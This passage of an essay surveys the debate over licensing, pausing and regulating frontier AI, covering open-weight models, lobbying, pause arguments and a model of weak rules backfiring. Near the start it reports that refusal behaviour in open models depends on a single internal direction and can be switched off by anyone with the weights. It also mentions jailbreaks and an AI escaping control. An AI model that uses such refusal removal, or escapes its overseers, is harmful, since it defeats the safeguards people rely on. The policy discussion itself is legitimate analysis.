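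1a3orn also expected open weights to produce better tools for understanding AI. People who can examine a model's internals get used to finding out why it misbehaves, as a programmer does with a debugger. With a closed model, they can only adjust their requests until something works. 1a3orn thought this difference in habits could have a huge effect over many years. There is good evidence that open models help this research. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Andy Arditi and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open models and found that each one's tendency to refuse harmful requests depended on a single direction in its internal activity. The finding was a real advance in interpretability, but it also gave anyone with the weights an easy way to switch the refusals off.

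The last argument was that open developers tend to build specialised models, which are mostly harmless and could make society sturdier. For example, a model that is good at finding software bugs would leave fewer bugs for a hostile AI to exploit. This argument has held up the worst, because the best open models are now large and general, though many people still adapt small models to particular jobs. A licence requirement for the best open models would cover systems much like the closed ones.

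1a3orn conceded that open development has drawbacks. Nobody can halt it if an unaligned AI is close to improving itself out of control, and open models spread power among many actors, which is bad if safety requires that only one or a few have it. 1a3orn weighed these drawbacks against the dangers of enforcing a ban, which might require a surveillance state.

### The case for licensing

Two days after 1a3orn's post, Markus Anderljung and colleagues (2023) made the case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and that copies spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, a duty to report to the government and, possibly, licences for deploying or even training frontier models. Their argument is strongest for open-weight models. If somebody discovers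 a month after release that such a model can help make a biological weapon, the developer can't recall it, so any useful check has to come before release.

Anderljung and colleagues admitted that licensing could centralise power in a few companies and that those companies might capture the regulator. Several co-authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which would presumably have been among the first to get licences.

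Howard's essay on "dislightenment" was largely a reply to this paper. Howard argued that licensing would divide the world into those who have a full model and can retrain it for any purpose, and those who can only use the products that the first group chooses to sell. This division would widen as AI became more powerful, so licensing would do the most harm in the very case its supporters feared. He wanted governments to regulate how people use AI and leave its development open, and warned that the effects of licensing might be irreversible.

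Both sides fear a mistake that nobody can undo, because a dangerous model's weights stay public once released and a company as strong as those in (d) won't easily give up its position. If a single release could kill millions of people, Howard's remedy of punishing the user afterwards comes too late. If the likelier catastrophe is a leading company losing control of its own system, a licence protects people only if the regulator is able and willing to refuse that company. The government described in (d) is no longer able to do so.

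### Who has lobbied for what

Nothing like Darren's law passed in 2025. DeepSeek released a strong open reasoning model that January, the Trump administration's AI plan encouraged open-weight models in July, and OpenAI published two of its own in August. Many of the best open models now come from China, so an American licence for training wouldn't cover them. To give American companies the monopoly in (d), Congress would also have to stop Americans from downloading foreign models.

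OpenAI, one of the leading companies, asked for something close to that in March 2025. In a submission to the American government, it urged the government to seek bans, at home and in allied countries, on Chinese models that posed privacy and security risks, and described DeepSeek as state-controlled. It also asked for relief from AI laws passed by individual US states.

Otherwise the companies' record doesn't fit (d) well. In the story they win their monopoly by promising safety, and Altman did ask the Senate to require licences in May 2023. But a month later Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that OpenAI had privately lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required safety plans for the most expensive models. After asking for changes, Anthropic judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor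 vetoed it, and in 2025 Anthropic endorsed the milder SB 53. That summer Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund a political group with more than $100 million to spend against strict state rules. For most of this period the large companies, with the partial exception of Anthropic, were more supportive of regulation in general than of particular bills.

They have since become more insistent. On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed a law requiring risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators inside the laboratories. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or release. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Altman and Brockman called the same day for shared limits on how capable AI may become.

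David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". According to VandeHei and Allen, he argues that the rules impose fixed costs, which a large laboratory with one family of models can absorb but which don't work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. Fixed costs do take up a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. A $20 million compliance bill would be 0.2% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue and 20% for one with $100 million.

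Whether small companies would ever get that bill depends on whom the law covers. Amodei is proposing rules for frontier AI, and a business that adapts a small model to read invoices is far from the frontier. Such a business may still have something to lose, and this is where Sacks's complaint is most convincing and closest to Darren's. Many custom models start from a large open one, so if the government blocked the release of large open models, the businesses that build on them would have to rely on the companies that sell access through APIs.

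The charge of regulatory capture is also about motive, and the evidence on that is mixed. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by six weeks before any rule required it to, which would be odd if it only wanted to exploit regulation. But a compulsory wait between models would tend to preserve the leaders' lead, and the export controls that Amodei wants would keep chips from Chinese competitors. The law could have these effects even if Amodei is entirely sincere, and scene (d) depends only on the effects.

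## Whether flawed regulation is still safer than none

A commenter under 1a3orn's post pointed out that aircraft manufacturing already has the problems in (a) and (b), and maybe (d), to some degree. The commenter still guessed that flying is safer with substantial regulation than without it. If that is right, regulation can have the problems described in the stories and still save lives, so the commenter asked what makes AI different.

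1a3orn answered that people disagree far more about what is safe in AI than in aviation. Some expect language models to level off and become harmless objects of study, while others expect them to kill everyone. Given this disagreement, 1a3orn thought a law might reflect the views of whoever happened to win a political fight, lock in ideas that everyone would reject two years later, or be a jumble that served only established companies.

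1a3orn didn't deny that regulation makes flying safer, but that gives little reason to expect AI rules to work as well. Aviation rules improve because investigators can study a crash and regulators can make every airline fix the fault. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, regulators grounded the plane worldwide until Boeing had changed its software. Nobody could do that after an extinction, so AI regulators would have to learn from smaller accidents and hope that the fatal one would have similar causes.

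1a3orn's answer works best against rules that tell companies how to make AI safe. It is weaker against rules that make them disclose what they know, because people who disagree about the danger can use the same information. Dean Ball, a policy writer who has worked on AI in the Trump White House, made a broader argument in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He said early rules could lock in the wrong tools and institutions, as well as a focus on the wrong problem, such as rogue AI when the real danger is concentrated power. Disclosure rules could have the same flaw if they required companies to disclose the wrong things.

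### How likely extinction is without the rules

Another commenter thought extinction was speculative and fairly distant, whereas rent-seeking, the use of political influence to enrich oneself at others' expense, was everywhere. Someone replied that the danger was about four years away and that "speculative" was an insult rather than an argument. They thought the hard innovations needed for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities, had already happened and most of the remaining work was scaling up. A sceptic answered that in four years the best model would be about as far ahead of GPT-4 as GPT-4 was of GPT-3.5.

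The four years end in July 2027. AI has already advanced much further than the sceptic expected, which makes it harder to dismiss the danger as distant but doesn't show how likely extinction is. A short deadline also makes slow agencies less useful. If the danger is four years away and an agency needs three years to write its rules, the rules will be in force for only one year before the danger arrives.

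How much risk there is without regulation affects how much failure a supporter can tolerate. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a rule works with probability *g* and then lowers the chance of extinction by *b*. If it fails, it raises the chance by *h*. On average, the rule helps when

*gb* > (1 − *g*)*h*.

Suppose also that a good rule halves the risk, and a bad one raises it halfway to 100%. If the risk starts at 80%, a good rule lowers it to 40% and a bad one raises it to 90%, so the rule is worth passing if *g* is above 0.2. If the risk starts at 5%, a good rule lowers it to 2.5% and a bad one raises it to 52.5%, so *g* has to be above 0.95.

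The symmetry between the two halves is only an assumption, and it probably overstates the harm a bad rule can do. Badly written safety checks seem unlikely to raise the risk from 5% to more than 50%. If a good rule cut the risk by a tenth and a bad one raised it by a tenth, *g* would have to be above 0.5 for the rule to reduce risk on average, whatever the starting risk. The starting risk would still affect the size of the reduction. With *g* at 0.6, the risk would fall by an average of 1.6 percentage points if it started at 80%, but only 0.1 if it started at 5%.

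A gain that small might not justify a delay. In the comments on *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett noted that about 0.7% of people died each year before the pandemic. If advanced AI could prevent those deaths, a one-year pause would have to cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points to benefit people alive today. Of the two gains in the illustration, 0.1 and 1.6 points, only the larger would be enough. Barnett put the risk at not much more than 10% and doubted that a pause would help much. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, accepted 0.7% as the threshold for people who care mostly about the living, but thought that a year's pause just as AGI arrived would improve the odds by at least ten points.

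Richard Ngo distrusted the reasoning of people who put the risk above 80%. Ngo thought the regulation they considered sufficient had a significant chance of itself causing an existential catastrophe, either through totalitarianism or because governments would be worse at alignment than companies. Ngo quoted the alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant, who argued that people who think everything is doomed should try not to mess anything up, since the best hope is that they are wrong. Kokotajlo replied that the same reasoning would rule out surgery on a patient who was likely to die without it.

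Garrabrant's warning matters less to someone who puts the risk at 80%. A bad rule can do harm only in the 20% of cases where humanity would otherwise have survived. Even if a bad rule ruined all of those cases, it would be worth passing a rule that could halve the risk if *g* were above one-third. The warning matters more if the 80% estimate is wrong, as Ngo suspected.

Kokotajlo was not enthusiastic about regulation in general and had told Ngo that regulatory capture was the most likely outcome. Kokotajlo feared a selective pause that would exempt the big companies that most needed to stop, and cited disillusionment about this as part of the reason for leaving OpenAI. At a minimum, Kokotajlo wanted companies to have to tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could run a secret AGI project. Kokotajlo also liked the idea of a full pause because a simple rule is harder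 to capture.

### Whether governments are likely to get it right

The two sides also disagree about *g*. Maxwell Tabarrok, whose post Kokotajlo was criticising, thought governments would do badly because they have the wrong incentives. Most of the harm from extinction would fall outside any one country and after the next election, while military AI brings power now. Tabarrok therefore expected governments to restrict civilian AI and race to build the dangerous kinds, just as they had held back nuclear power while building nuclear weapons. His view is darker than that of 1a3orn, who portrays officials as mostly clumsy.

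The commenter cousin_it asked why anyone would then trust companies, which care about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that companies take account of the future through the value of their assets. A retiring farmer, for example, won't exhaust the soil, because that would lower the price of the farm. This incentive protects the soil, but it does much less to prevent extinction. A company's owners can lose no more than everything they have, which is a tiny part of what everyone else would lose, so they have reason to take risks that the rest of the world would refuse.

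Tabarrok also repeated 1a3orn's example of the National Environmental Policy Act. One reply was that the Clean Air Act and the bans on leaded petrol and on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, are equally fair comparisons. The better comparison depends on the rule. An agency that must approve every large training run would resemble environmental review, while a fixed limit on compute would be closer to a ban on a chemical. Scientists could tell that the lead ban was working because they can measure lead in the air and in children's blood, but nobody can measure extinction risk that way.

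1a3orn's other example, the review boards for research on human subjects, has also been used to argue for regulation. According to LessWrong's *Regulation and AI Risk*, Yampolskiy and Fox proposed similar boards for AGI research in 2012. In 2010, McGinnis had argued that governments should fund research instead of regulating, partly because rules would have to be global to succeed.

*Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* argues that plain incompetence is likely to make AI regulation harmful, but concedes that having no rules for the environment, public health or finance would probably be worse than having the bad ones we have. It therefore needs a reason to think AI is different. One commenter expected AI rules to be the usual mixture of useless, harmful and helpful, and thought a single good one could be enormously valuable. That is fair, but a harmful rule that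 was hard to repeal could also do a lot of damage.

### A real proposal and its threshold

These arguments can be applied to a specific proposal from August 2023, when *Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)* (Larsen, 2023) announced a Washington advocacy group that wanted a "stop button for AI". The Center for AI Policy proposed a federal authority to monitor hardware and license frontier AI, with strict liability for severe harm. The group said this would not impede the vast majority of AI developers.

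Readers doubted it. A model would need a licence if it passed any of several thresholds, including scoring 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, or being trained on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). One commenter pointed out that the token threshold would cover nearly every open language model from the previous six months.

Larsen acknowledged that probably no existing model could cause a catastrophe. The test threshold was just above 68.9%, the score of Llama 2, then the best open model, so that the government could prevent open models from advancing further. Larsen explained that the authority could restrict any model the definition covered but would not restrict all of them, and promised a fast track for the obviously harmless ones. After the criticism, Larsen dropped the data threshold and planned to exempt existing open models.

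These were sensible changes, but another commenter raised a problem they couldn't fix. Suppose that 10²⁷ operations are dangerous with today's methods, and that better algorithms double what each operation achieves every year. After ten years, each operation would achieve about a thousand times as much, so 10²⁴ operations would do the same work. A threshold low enough to stay safe for a decade would therefore cover many developers. The group would struggle to both prevent the danger and leave most developers alone for long.

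One participant in the discussion suspected that the critics' real disagreement was about whether AI doom was likely. Another replied, with some bitterness, that LessWrong had always included people who thought the risk was small, and that campaigners were now pushing policies those people would hate while playing down the side effects. Both complaints are plausible. Someone who puts the risk at 80% can reasonably accept a rule that covers many harmless models, but still shouldn't tell people who think the risk is small that it will cover hardly any.

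Tom McGrath, an interpretability researcher, cited 1a3orn's post in a similar discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. McGrath expected any AI regulator to over-represent either the big companies or the effective altruism community, which has close ties to those companies, and found some of 1a3orn's points relevant to the danger of over-representing the companies. McGrath thought the regulator would probably squash open-source AI as a result, even though open-source AI was still beneficial.

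### Arguments against a pause

That autumn, the same forum held a debate about pausing AI. Scott Alexander wrote in *Pause For Thought* that the organisers couldn't find anyone to defend the six-month pause from the famous open letter. Most people thought the companies would need longer than six months to prepare their next big models anyway. Chips would also keep improving during a pause, so progress might jump when it ended.

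Nora Belrose, who worked on interpretability at the nonprofit EleutherAI, argued that a pause would do harm partly by leaving alignment researchers with nothing better than GPT-4 to study. This resembles 1a3orn's complaint in (c) about wasted safety research. Her argument is weaker against a pause that begins now, if Amodei is right that today's models are good enough to learn from.

Barnett considered a halt that every country joins, which (c) leaves out. Barnett estimated that a training run of about 10²⁴ operations might eventually be enough for computers to match the human brain. A run that size cost around $1 million in 2023, and the price keeps falling. Even if a ban made hardware eleven times as expensive, about a decade of progress could bring the price back down. Barnett thought a worldwide halt would probably need a global police state to last more than a few decades, but still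 supported some regulation, including licences to deploy powerful AI.

One reply was that most of the benefit of pushing for a pause comes from shorter and milder measures, which don't require a police state. Wei Dai, whose parents had lived under totalitarianism, argued in a comment on Tabarrok's post that AGI itself makes totalitarianism more likely, and supported a pause partly to gain time to prevent that. Barnett's argument is therefore strong against a permanent halt but applies much less to one that lasts a few years.

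Later in 2023, in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Barnett criticised people who wanted to promote stupid laws because they happened to slow AI down. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* makes a related complaint from a much more pessimistic position. In its scenario, campaigners win laws against jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards) or against AI that helps with biological weapons. The companies spend billions fixing those problems and carry on. Politicians believe they have dealt with AI and are annoyed when the same campaigners come back to say that the real danger was something else, and everyone dies a bit later. The post recommends explaining extinction risk to politicians from the start.

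1a3orn has since added that "Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk" no longer fully represents their views. A commenter defended imperfect rules with some made-up odds. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI will advance slowly enough to give warnings, and that modest rules would work half the time if it did but never if it advanced fast. Modest rules would then have a 40% chance of success, compared with 5% for a more drastic strategy that works equally well in either case. The reasoning is sound for those odds, but campaigners can often do both, by supporting a modest bill and being honest about why they think it isn't enough.

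### When a weak rule lowers safety

Most of these arguments depend on guesses about how officials will behave. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show that a rule can lower safety even when officials enforce it perfectly.

The model has two companies. A developer builds a general-purpose AI, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The regulator moves first, setting a minimum safety level for one or both. The companies then bargain over how to share the revenue. The developer brings the AI to safety level *s*₀, and the specialist raises it to *s*₁. Either can walk away, in which case both get nothing. In the simplest version, with the constants set to 1, their profits are

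developer: *δs*₁ − *s*₀²

specialist: (1 − *δ*)*s*₁ − (*s*₁ − *s*₀)²

where *δ* is the developer's share of the revenue. Customers pay more for safer products, and each extra bit of safety costs more than the last. The table gives the results if the companies split the revenue equally.

| Minimum safety level | Developer's safety level | Final safety level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
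|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

When only the specialist has to meet a minimum safety level, the developer can stop spending on safety because the law will make the specialist do the work. The specialist does just enough to comply, and the product ends up slightly less safe than it would have been without the law. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in the simple version of their model, for any revenue split that gives both companies a share, some weak minimum of this kind will backfire. A minimum at or above the unregulated safety level can't backfire.

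With suitable minimums for both, safety doubles and both companies earn more. Each company's spending on safety raises the other's revenue, so both would gain if both spent more, but neither can trust the other to do so unless the law requires it. This gives companies an honest commercial reason to ask for regulation, so such a request is not proof of regulatory capture.

The model leaves out most of what worried 1a3orn. Its regulator can measure safety and never requires the wrong thing. Its companies invest in safety because customers pay for it, whereas extinction would mostly harm people who never bought the product. The result is most relevant to proposals like Howard's to regulate only how people use AI. The recent state laws put their main duties on the developer, so they avoid this particular problem.

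Light rules may still be too weak to do much good directly. In 2026 one supporter of a global ban on superintelligence argued that they are worth having anyway, mainly because they prepare for stronger ones. Safety tests and whistleblower protection could reveal a frightening incident while there was still time to act, and a government can't enforce a ban if it doesn't know who can build advanced AI. The same writer admitted that a weak law might instead use up the political support for a strong one. Psychologists have studied whether agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a bigger one, with mixed results.
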